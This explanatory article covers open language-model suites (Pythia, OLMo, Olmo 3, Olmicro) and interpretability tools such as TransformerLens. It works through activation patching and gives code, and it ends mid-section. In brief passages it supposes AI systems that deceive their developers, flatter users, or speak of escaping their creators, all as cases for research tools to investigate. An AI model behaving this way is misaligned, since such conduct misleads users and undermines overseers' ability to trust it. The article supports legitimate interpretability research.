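# Open Model Suites and Interpretability Libraries in Alignment Research

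## What must be in place before an experiment on a language model can start?

An open model suite is a set of language models of different sizes, trained the same way so that researchers can compare them. The developers publish the trained models and, in the most useful cases, also the training text and copies of the models saved during training. An interpretability library is software for reading and changing the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers outside the large AI companies have gained access to both since about 2022. The best-known suites are Pythia, from the nonprofit group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the best-known libraries are TransformerLens and nnsight. Google DeepMind has also released Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made dictionaries that break a model's internal numbers into features a person can sometimes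 recognise.

Much of the demand comes from alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend and to find out when they do not. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a system is aligned. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that it might be hard to tell whether a very capable system behaves well because it is aligned or because it has learned to deceive or to exploit flaws in its training. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he thought real-life examples of such problems were starting to appear, and he wanted interpretability to establish how worrying they are. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers routinely discover capabilities of a large model, some of them problematic, years after training it.

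Researchers who want to know when a bad tendency arose, or which text taught it, also need a record of the model's training. Nanda told AXRP that the core of the field is understanding one finished model, but he suspected that some internal parts would make sense only as leftovers from an earlier stage of training, like vestigial organs. He knew of no case at the time.

### What a transformer computes

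A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Almost all large language models are transformers, which compute these probabilities in a fixed sequence of steps.

The model first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in the text. GPT-2 small, a model from OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 release and a favourite subject of interpretability research ever since, uses 768 numbers per token; the largest models use tens of thousands. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads that run in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that handles each token position separately. Neither part replaces the vector at a position. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

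x ← x + (sum of the head outputs)

x ← x + MLP(x)

The name for this running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. (Real models also rescale the vectors along the way.)

Only the attention heads move information between positions. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, a head's output at position i is W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j. Here x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are matrices fixed by training. A_ij is the attention weight, the share that position j contributes to the result at position i. The head calculates it by comparing a "query" vector from position i with a "key" vector from position j.

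Matrices such as W_V and W_O are among the model's parameters, or weights, which stay the same whatever the input text. An activation is a vector that the model computes while processing a text, such as the residual stream at one position after layer 5 or the output of one head, and it changes with the text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one point in training. Developers usually pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, refuse some requests or reason at length before answering.

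### Which heads let the model answer "Mary"?

Most readers would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. The question is then which of the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) produce this behavior.

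Activation patching is the standard way to find out what an activation causes. It replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher stores the output of every head.
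2. In the corrupted run, the sentence has one changed word: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted sentence again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one head with the stored value from the clean run.

If the answer swings back towards "Mary", that head carries information which separates the two sentences. The usual measure is the logit difference, LD, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

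effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original answer. If the clean run favours Mary by 3 and the corrupted run favours John by 3, a patched run that favours neither name scores 0.5. The researcher repeats the patched run for each of the 144 heads and plots the scores.

Wang and colleagues mainly used a finer variant, path patching, which lets the change act only along chosen connections between parts of the model. They found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the output. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But the account is incomplete. A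 deliberate search for failures found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. The field was young, and despite these gaps Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, counted the circuit as perhaps the third to be well understood in any real model.

Patching has pitfalls that affect how long it takes to get an experiment right. Zhang and Nanda found that patching single heads detected at most one of the three name movers, and that corrupting the sentence with random noise instead of a swapped name picked out a different set of heads. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that putting clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while putting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each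 do the same job, breaking one may have almost no visible effect. GPT-2 small has this redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The experiment needs the weights of a model that can do the task. It also needs access to the model's activations, which in practice means hooks, functions that a researcher attaches to points in the model to read or change the activations there. The other requirements are patching code, matched pairs of sentences, and a way to score the answers. A feature dictionary is optional. Once patching has shown that a head matters, the researcher can use the dictionary to find which recognisable features the head's output contains. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies such sparse features to the same task in the same small model.

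### Open-weight and fully open models

Nobody outside OpenAI could have run this experiment on the company's closed models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text and returns text through a hidden procedure. Outside researchers cannot attach a hook to such a model. It may also become unavailable. Chen and colleagues once compared two versions of GPT-3.5, but no one can repeat the comparison because neither version is still available.

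An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, but its training data and code may stay secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most public releases called "open source" are actually open-weight. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) classifies Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 and the Mistral models as open-weight and OLMo as fully open. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) calls it "open-washing" when companies take the reputational or legal benefit of openness without being open in substance.

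How much openness a researcher needs depends on the question. GPT-2's open weights were enough to find the name movers. Researchers would also need checkpoints to study when the name movers formed during pretraining, and the training text to study which documents encouraged them. Michaelov and colleagues similarly conclude that a closed model is never sufficient for research on mechanisms and that an open-weight model is only sometimes sufficient.

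### The four parts of setup cost

A researcher spends working time, computing time and money on setup before an experiment gives its first result. Setup has four parts, and some take far more time and money than others.

Training the model is by far the most expensive prerequisite. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 graphics processors, with about 47 days for pretraining and 9 for post-training. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This figure covers one run of a settled training recipe and excludes the research behind it, but researchers who download the finished model pay for neither.

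Hosting means keeping the model in memory on suitable hardware. This is easy for GPT-2 small, which the TransformerLens quick-start example runs on an ordinary processor. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF* that the weights alone of a 530-billion-parameter model fill about a terabyte of graphics memory. Free weights of that size are of limited use to a group without the hardware to load them. A group that has the hardware must still spread the model over several machines and fit the experiment's code around that arrangement.

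Researchers need code that gives them access to the model's internal calculations. Software for running transformers is designed for speed, so it typically stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one big matrix. The program never computes the contribution of a single head separately, so a researcher who needs it, as in the Mary and John experiment, has to take the calculation apart. Other models arrange and name their parts differently, which means more work for each new one. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a tradeoff between two ways of getting access. A custom reimplementation offers the same interface for every model, but someone must adapt it by hand to each architecture, and its numbers can drift from those of the original. Using the original code directly keeps the numbers exact but leaves the naming inconsistent. Either way, somebody has to check the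 code, because a hook on the wrong vector can still produce a plausible plot.

The remaining step, for experiments that use feature dictionaries, is to train them. This means running the model over a large amount of text, collecting the activations at a chosen place in the model and fitting a separate network to them, then repeating this for every other place of interest. One group can do this work for many others. For example, Anthropic released open tools for tracing computation through models, and for Google's Gemma these tools rely on transcoders (sparse networks that imitate a model's MLP layers) from the Gemma Scope project.

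All of this comes before the first result, and each later run usually takes little time. On a machine with H100 processors, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues loaded Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in about 6 seconds and patched a batch of 32 Mary and John sentences in about a third of a second. At that rate, a sweep over all 1,024 heads of the model would take roughly six minutes. If setup takes time S and each run takes time r, the total for n runs is S + n·r. For a first experiment on a small model, S is nearly the whole total, and most of it is somebody's working time. For a search over millions of sentences in a very large model, r matters much more.

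A resource can therefore greatly reduce one term without changing the other. A published checkpoint removes the need to train a model but doesn't make later runs any faster. A library may load models more slowly than hand-written code and still save its user a week of work.

### Inside and outside Anthropic in 2021 and 2022

*Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal tool that, by the end of 2021, handled hosting and access code for Anthropic's staff. The tool started a server for any of the company's models, given only a name and the location of the saved parameters. A researcher connected to the server from a notebook, an interactive page for writing and running code, and could attach a function to any of the model's named "probe points" to save the activation there or return a changed one. The server ran the function next to the model, so a search for the ten tokens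 that activate each neuron most strongly, for example, did not require sending huge amounts of data to the researcher's own machine.

Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, though it relied on a lot of existing Anthropic infrastructure. It was designed for very large models, but the team soon used it for essentially all its interpretability work, including on models small enough for a single notebook. This was partly because servers could stay up with popular models already loaded, which shortened the "time to first plot". Elhage and colleagues borrowed this measure from users of the Julia programming language and thought machine-learning researchers tended to overlook it. They published the design and invited other laboratories to get in touch, but the code itself was too closely tied to Anthropic's systems to be useful elsewhere.

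Researchers usually wrote hooks by hand in PyTorch, the common programming framework for neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe researchers building custom hooks and modified networks for each experiment. This is manageable for one small model, but the next group to study the same question may have to start again from nothing.

Nanda built TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic. In *Transformer Lens*, the introduction to the library, he explained that he had tried independent research and become "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was good free software for using and training models, but very little for working out what went on inside them. He modelled the library's core features on Garcon's interface. He said he wanted to keep the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result as small as possible, so that research would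 feel like play.

TransformerLens was first called EasyTransformer, according to *Getting Started* in its documentation, and Wang and colleagues published the code for the Mary and John study in a repository called Easy-Transformer. They therefore seem to have used an early version of the library for at least part of their work on the circuit, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list the study among those with custom hooks. Nanda thought that "you don't need large models or tons of compute", and that many important open problems could be solved with a small model in a free online notebook. He did not try to make large models cheaper to train or host.

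## What do Pythia, OLMo and later suites release?

EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 so that researchers could study when a model learns something and from which text. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) sets three conditions for a scientific suite. The models and their training text must be public. Each checkpoint must come with a record of exactly which text the model had been trained on by then, and all the models must see the text in the same order. The design must also stay consistent from the smallest model to the largest. The paper found no existing suite that met all three conditions. Meta's OPT had nine models but only two checkpoints for some of them, BLOOM had eight checkpoints, and GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's earlier series, had 30.

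### The same text for eight sizes

Pythia comes in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, its own collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. Each of the 16 models processed about 300 billion tokens. EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per model: one before any training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps through the final step, 143,000. All 2,464 checkpoints are free to download under the Apache 2.0 licence.

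The names of the smaller models are a poor guide to their size because they include the parameters in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. In the smallest model, only 18.9 million of the 70 million parameters lie outside these tables. Biderman and colleagues recommend counting only the parameters outside the tables. By that count, the largest model in the suite is about 600 times the size of the smallest.

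Within each half of the Pythia suite, every model read the same batches in the same order. Suppose that at step 60,000 the 6.9-billion-parameter model can complete a sentence about a rare mineral and the 410-million-parameter model can't. Both have read the same documents about the mineral, the same number of times and equally recently, so exposure to the text cannot explain the gap. If the two models came from different developers, differences in exposure could easily explain it, and nobody could check without both corpora. A researcher who compares two checkpoints of one Pythia model also knows exactly which text the model processed in between.

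For the sake of consistency, EleutherAI accepted some choices that suit small models badly. It used one batch size of about two million tokens throughout, at least four times the usual figure for models under a billion parameters. It also ran the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, a design then in fashion for the largest models but not recommended for small ones. Instead of GPT-2's two updates to the residual stream, a Pythia layer makes one (again leaving out the rescaling):

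x ← x + (sum of the head outputs) + MLP(x)

The attention heads and the MLP in each Pythia layer read the same x, so the MLP cannot use what the heads in its layer write. Anyone tracing a circuit has to look for a head's effect on MLPs in later layers. Neither choice seems to have hurt performance, since the models did about as well as OPT models of the same size.

Pythia keeps conditions other than size well matched across its models, but not perfectly. The peak learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, falls from 0.001 in the smallest model to 0.00012 in the two largest. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, fewer than the 410-million-parameter model's 24, and its attention heads have 256 dimensions each, compared with 64 in the smaller model. Comparing individual heads across sizes is therefore less precise than comparing what the models can do. EleutherAI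 also trained each size only once on each corpus, so part of any difference could be due to chance.

### From a checkpoint number to the training text

Every training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the amount of text behind a checkpoint is a simple product:

tokens seen = step × 1,024 × 2,048 = step × 2,097,152

After step 65,000, Biderman and colleagues saw the larger Pythia models begin to do better on facts whose terms were frequent in the corpus. At 2,097,152 tokens per step, a model has by then read 65,000 × 2,097,152 = 136,314,880,000 tokens, or 45% of its training total.

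The exact sequences are just as easy to locate. The 65,000 completed steps used sequences 0 to 66,559,999, and the next step uses 66,560,000 to 66,561,023. EleutherAI supplies the text as files of token numbers, and a script that rebuilds the data loader, the program that fed the text to the models. The researcher gives the script a range of steps, and the script returns the batches for those steps. The researcher then converts the token numbers into words with Pythia's tokenizer.

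Suppose the model fails a question at step 65,000 and answers it correctly at step 66,000. The 1,000 batches in between hold 1,024,000 sequences, about 2.1 billion tokens or 0.7% of the training run, so searching them for the relevant terms is fairly easy. The search finds only possible causes, because the model may have learned most of what it needed from earlier text. To test whether a passage mattered, a researcher can restart training from step 65,000 with the passage removed or altered. The public training code allows this, and Biderman and colleagues used the same approach when they changed the gender of pronouns in the data late in training.

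Searching the Pile directly can give a wrong picture of what a Pythia model was trained on. The Pile comes to 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, and the standard models never reached about a tenth of it. The deduplicated copy holds only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it began a second pass at around step 98,700 and were then trained on some documents twice. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to count with the supplied data loader. Researchers can also compare checkpoints from before and after the second pass began to study the effect of repeated data.

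### OLMo from 2024 to early 2025

Pythia's models were only pretrained, so they continue text but were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. By 2024 they were also small compared with the models people used. In February 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, released the first OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Developers at the time released very different amounts of material. *OLMo* (2024) notes that Mixtral came with weights and a brief report, that the Mosaic models' developer described the make-up of its dataset without releasing the data, and that Falcon's developers released part of theirs. The paper counts Pythia and BLOOM as the most open. Ai2 matched them by releasing OLMo's training data, training and evaluation code, checkpoints and training logs. The training data, Dolma, contains about three trillion tokens. Each OLMo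 model was trained on at least two trillion tokens, roughly seven times as many as a Pythia model, and was released with more than 500 checkpoints. OLMo's code also has a function that lists the contents of a numbered batch, much like Pythia's loader.

An April 2024 update to OLMo improved the data mixture, and OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters followed between November 2024 and spring 2025. The 7B and 13B models trained on up to 5 trillion tokens and the 32B on up to 6 trillion. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2*, the 32B model is the first fully open one to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of popular academic benchmarks.

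The more useful change for alignment research was probably in post-training. Ai2 published a separate OLMo 2 model for each stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a paper on post-training, lists the 7B base model, a version after supervised tuning, a version after preference tuning, and the final instruction-following model. For the 1B model, it also lists an extra checkpoint from the reinforcement learning stage.

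OLMo 2 is a less controlled suite than Pythia. Ai2 released the sizes months apart and trained them on different amounts of text, so a difference between the 7B and the 32B could come from the parameter count or from the extra text. Comparisons between training steps or stages of a single model don't have this problem.

### The stages of Olmo 3

Ai2 released Olmo 3 (earlier versions were spelled OLMo) in November 2025, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, calls a model's final weights a "shallow snapshot" of its training. To give a fuller record, Ai2 released the data and checkpoints from every stage of development, which it calls the model flow. It also published the training logs and code, according to the announcement on Interconnects, a newsletter by Nathan Lambert, who then worked at Ai2.

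The base model goes through three stages, whose sizes the *Olmo 3 Technical Report Summary* gives:

1. Pretraining uses about 5.9 trillion tokens of general text.
2. Midtraining uses 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering.
3. Long-context extension uses another 50 to 100 billion tokens, with many long PDF documents, so that the model can handle longer inputs.

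The flow then splits into a Think branch, where Ai2 trained the model to reason at length before answering, and an Instruct branch, where it trained the model to answer directly. Both branches have the same three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers to the same question, shifting probability towards the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own answers and a program scores them, for example by checking the final number in a mathematics problem or running the model's code.

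A researcher can use the stages much like Pythia's checkpoints, to narrow down where a behaviour came from. If the final Instruct model flatters its users, for example, the researcher can give the same test to the base model and to the version saved after each step. If flattery is rare after supervised fine-tuning and common after preference optimisation, the preference pairs are the obvious place to look, and anyone can download and read them. It would still be unclear whether the pairs taught flattery or brought out a tendency the model had learned in pretraining.

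The RL-Zero models address a version of this problem. Ai2 trained them by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised or preference tuning first. Outside studies of reinforcement learning often start from an open-weight base model whose pretraining data is secret. If that data includes the test problems, or many worked solutions like them, a higher score after training could come more from memorization than from the rewards. With an RL-Zero model, researchers can search all the data the base model was trained on before reinforcement learning began.

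For Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, Ai2 ran the reinforcement learning of the 32B reasoning model for longer, so researchers now have two versions that differ mainly in how much reinforcement learning they had. Ai2 also built a 32B Instruct model but did not train a new base model. The downloads in *Answering in the User's Variety* show that the Instruct model's supervised, preference and final versions all descend from the Olmo 3 base.

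*Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Google of whether the published material is enough to rebuild a model. The team repeated pretraining and midtraining from scratch with different software on a different kind of chip, and their model matched Ai2's on both the training curve and held-out measures. This is strong evidence that the recipe for those two stages is complete. However, Ai2 staff co-wrote the paper, so outsiders working only from the files might have a harder time. The project did not cover post-training, which has more separate parts.

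### How OlmoTrace matches an answer to training text

Pythia's loader takes a training step and returns the text used at that step. OlmoTrace, which Ai2 added to its public demonstration site in April 2025, searches the training data for text that the model has written. Ai2 (2025) says it searches several trillion tokens in real time and shows the documents that contain matching text.

The program looks for stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the corpus and ignores any stretch that lies inside a longer match. To search quickly, it uses a prebuilt index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All copies of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program finds them by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search. For a corpus of four trillion tokens, this takes about log₂(4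 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 halvings.

Most matches are uninformative because phrases like "one of the most important" occur everywhere. OlmoTrace therefore multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which favors long matches and rare words. For example, five tokens that each make up a hundredth of the corpus give (10⁻²)⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, while five that each make up a ten-thousandth give 10⁻²⁰. OlmoTrace then retrieves a few documents for each remaining match and ranks them by how much they overlap with the whole conversation.

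A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document, since it may have seen the same point worded differently in many others. The lack of a match does not mean the model made something up. The tool is most useful for long, unusual passages. If a model produces a threatening speech about escaping its creators, and three of its sentences come from a published short story, recitation becomes a much more plausible explanation.

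### Olmicro and the limits of Pythia

On 30 November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small base models that it presents as a successor to Pythia. They have 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 intermediate checkpoints for the five models, most of them saved every 1,000 steps. According to Ai2's download page, *Olmicro*, the release also includes the full training state, which consists of the parameters and the running averages that the training program keeps for each one. Without those averages, a resumed run does not continue quite as the original would have.

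*Olmicro* (2026), an account of the suite's technical report, lists four things that hold Pythia back.

- Even the 12B model scores at chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and below 5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
- No Pythia model can take in more than 2,048 tokens at once.
- All of them are standard transformers, while some newer models mix in other kinds of layer.
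- They went through a single stage of pretraining, without the midtraining and long-context stages that are now common.

Weak ability is the most serious of these problems for alignment research. If a model cannot solve school problems, researchers cannot use it to study how step-by-step reasoning develops during training, or whether the steps a model writes down are the ones it used. Pythia is still good for studying memorisation and other things that weak models also do.

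According to *Olmicro*, other small models did not fill the gap. Most were released only as final weights. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models also learned partly by imitating a larger teacher model, so a difference between two sizes may reflect the teacher rather than the size. The strong fully open families, including Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus, start at about 7 billion parameters, which makes repeated pretraining experiments expensive.

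Olmicro 2.7B averages 56.5 on Ai2's set of benchmarks, about the same as the similarly sized SmolLM3. All five models accept up to 64,000 tokens. Scores rise smoothly with size, and a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging for researchers who hope to learn about larger models from smaller ones.

Pythia trains every model on the same text, so the smallest model gets about 15,900 tokens per non-embedding parameter and the largest only 26. Olmicro fixes that ratio at 2,000 during pretraining, so the amount of text grows with model size, from 423 billion tokens to 5.07 trillion. Midtraining and long-context extension then add 100 billion tokens each at every size. Olmicro lets researchers compare models that have had the same amount of training for their size, but comparing models trained on exactly the same text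 is less simple. After 423 billion tokens, the smallest model has finished pretraining and its learning rate has dropped to zero, while the largest is a twelfth of the way through.

Ai2 also made the training stages easier to run separately in Olmicro than in Olmo 3. In Olmo 3, the training program carries its running averages from one stage into the next. In Olmicro, each stage ends with a learning rate of zero, and the next loads only the weights, without the running averages. A researcher can therefore begin midtraining from any pretraining checkpoint, for instance to test whether some kind of data has a different effect early on.

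The new architecture has a price for interpretability. Four of every five layers are Gated DeltaNet layers, which do not look back at earlier tokens one by one. Each of their heads keeps a matrix S of fixed size as a running memory and updates it at every token:

S_t = α_t · S_{t−1}(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

Here k_t is a key, a vector that acts as an address, v_t is the content to store there, and I is the identity matrix. The number β_t sets how thoroughly the head overwrites what it had stored at that address, and α_t sets how much of the old memory survives. To read from the memory, the head multiplies S_t by a query vector. Because S_t never grows, long inputs need much less memory than in an ordinary transformer. But this kind of layer doesn't compute the attention weights A_ij, which showed which name a head attended to in the Mary and John study. Only six of the 2.7B model's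 30 layers have such weights to inspect. Activation patching still works in the other 24, though the researcher has to reason about what a head stored and when it faded.

Unlike Olmicro, Pythia includes checkpoints from the first 512 training steps, ten in all. Its plain architecture is also closer to that of the models used in most published work on circuits. Ai2 reports good mathematics results after further tuning Olmicro, but it released only the base models, not the tuned versions or the code that produced them. Olmo 3 is therefore still the suite to use for studying refusals, flattery or reasoning.

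| Release | Sizes | Text per model | Checkpoints | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | 8, from 70M to 12B, on two versions of the Pile | About 300B tokens at every size | 154 per model, ten of them in the first 512 steps | None |
| OLMo (2024) | 1B and 7B | At least 2T tokens | More than 500 per model | Basic instruction tuning |
| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B | Up to 6T tokens | During training and after each post-training step | Midtraining, supervised, preference and reinforcement learning |
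| Olmo 3 and 3.1 (2025) | 7B and 32B | About 6T tokens | During training and after each stage | As OLMo 2, plus long context, separate reasoning models and RL-Zero |
| Olmicro (2026) | 5, from 275M to 2.7B | 0.6T to 5.3T tokens, growing with size | 1,707 in all, with full training state | Midtraining and long context only |

Marin and Apertus are also fully open, and each offers something that these suites lack. Marin, led from Stanford, publishes the plans and logs of its experiments while they are still running, including those that fail. Apertus, from a group of Swiss institutions, covers more than 1,000 languages and excludes websites whose owners have objected to AI training. Similar objections have already made Pythia's training data harder to obtain.

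### The dispute over the Pile

The Pile included Books3, the text of nearly 200,000 books copied from a pirate site. In August 2023 the archive hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, and authors have since cited the collection in lawsuits against several AI companies. The complete Pile no longer has an official public download. EleutherAI's code repository has linked to separate copies of Pythia's training batches on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In these copies, the text is already converted to token numbers and shuffled into training order.

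The worked example above depends on those copies, and their future is uncertain because they contain the disputed books in encoded form. A version of the Pile without the copyrighted parts also circulates. It is good enough for looking up what kinds of text the models were trained on, but not for reconstructing the batch at a particular step, such as step 65,000, because removing documents shifts everything that came after them.

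In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, along with two 7B models trained on it. The dataset gives future suites safer training data, but it does not change the hundreds of billions of tokens that the existing Pythia models were trained on. The Pythia checkpoints are not affected, and experiments that need only the models can continue.

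### Departures from Ai2

OLMo has lost senior staff. On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving. GeekWire reported that within weeks Microsoft had hired him, OLMo co-lead Hanna Hajishirzi and two other senior figures. It later counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Nathan Lambert, who had led much of OLMo's post-training, also left in 2026 to work independently.

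Money was part of the reason. Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with money for specific proposals, and that they expected it to favour practical applications over building open models. The fund replied that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still working out its own strategy. GeekWire reported that all of Ai2's 2026 programmes were already fully funded.

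Ai2's spokesperson called the losses "a small number of departures" and said the mission had not changed. That plays down the loss of the people who built the flagship models, but Ai2 has resources to continue. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia have committed $152 million over five years to a project for open scientific models. Noah Smith, who stayed, leads it. The project's computing cluster came online in 2026, and Ai2 said Olmo researchers were consulting scientists about what future models should do.

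The releases since then partly support Ai2's account. In October 2026 it published Olmo-core 3, software for training models of up to trillions of parameters. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, called it one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo. At the end of November, Ai2 began a week of releases with Olmicro and restated its commitment to open research. The next day, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented a 4-billion-parameter research agent with its code and data. Ai2's *Molmo 3* presented a family of vision-language models, also with training data. Ai2 is still producing fully open work, but most of it is small or specialised.

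No successor to the 32B models of Olmo 3.1, then a year old, had appeared by early December 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert warned that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind the leading laboratories as they had ever been, and falling further behind. Lambert had left Ai2 partly to work on this problem, and so had an interest in stressing it, but the release record is consistent with the warning. Researchers can keep using the Olmo 3 files whatever happens at Ai2, but the newest model with a complete public record of its post-training may increasingly differ from the systems whose behaviour they want to explain.

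## How do TransformerLens and nnsight let a researcher read and change activations?

Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual software for running open models such as Pythia and Olmo, returns the logits and, on request, the residual stream after each layer, but changing an activation partway through a run takes extra code. TransformerLens and nnsight both supply that code. TransformerLens gives a model's activations fixed names, and the researcher attaches functions that read or change them. With nnsight, the researcher writes ordinary Python about an activation as if the model had already computed it, and the instructions take effect when the model does compute it.

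### Named hook points in TransformerLens

A hook point is a labelled place in the model's calculation. The activation passes through it unchanged unless the researcher has attached a function. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is the residual stream entering the first layer, and `blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern` holds the attention weights A_ij of every head in layer 9. `blocks.9.attn.hook_z` holds each head's weighted sum Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j, before the head multiplies it by W_O. TransformerLens counts layers and heads from zero, so GPT-2 small has layers 0 to 11.

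Researchers mostly use two TransformerLens functions to read and change activations. `run_with_cache` runs the model once and returns the logits and a cache, a dictionary of activations keyed by hook name. `run_with_hooks` takes a text and a list of pairs, each a hook name and a function. When the run reaches a named point, TransformerLens passes the activation to the paired function, and the model continues with whatever that function returns. After the run, TransformerLens detaches the functions, so the next run starts from an unmodified model.

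The cache is enough for reading activations. After one cached run on the Mary and John sentence, `cache["blocks.9.attn.hook_pattern"][0, 9, -1]` lists how strongly head 9 of layer 9 attends from the last word to each token. Wang and colleagues identified this head as a name mover, so it should attend strongly to "Mary".

Activation patching needs both functions. This program patches each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and scores the result:

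```python
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
clean     = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
mary, john = model.to_single_token(" Mary"), model.to_single_token(" John")

def LD(logits):                       # logit difference at the last position
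    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)               # clean run
LD_clean, LD_corrupted = LD(clean_logits), LD(model(corrupted)) # corrupted run

def effect(layer, head):                                        # patched run
    name = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
    def swap(z, hook):
        z[:, :, head] = cache[name][:, :, head]
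        return z
    patched = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(name, swap)])
    return (LD(patched) - LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean - LD_corrupted)

scores = [[effect(l, h) for h in range(12)] for l in range(12)]
```

The first line inside `swap` performs the patch by overwriting one head's values with those from the clean run. `hook_z` holds the input to W_O, and W_O is the same in both runs, so patching there has the same effect as replacing the head's output. The last line of `effect` calculates the patching score described in the first section.

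Small changes to the program allow other experiments. Writing `z[:, -1, head]` on both sides of the assignment patches only the last word, which shows whether the head matters there or earlier in the sentence. Swapping the roles of the two sentences tests whether a head is necessary instead of sufficient. Setting the head's values to zero removes its contribution.

The two sentences must have the same number of tokens, because `swap` copies position by position. If one name took two tokens and the other took one, the full patch would stop with an error. A patch at a single position could run without an error and copy the activation of the wrong word.

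### One standard form for every model

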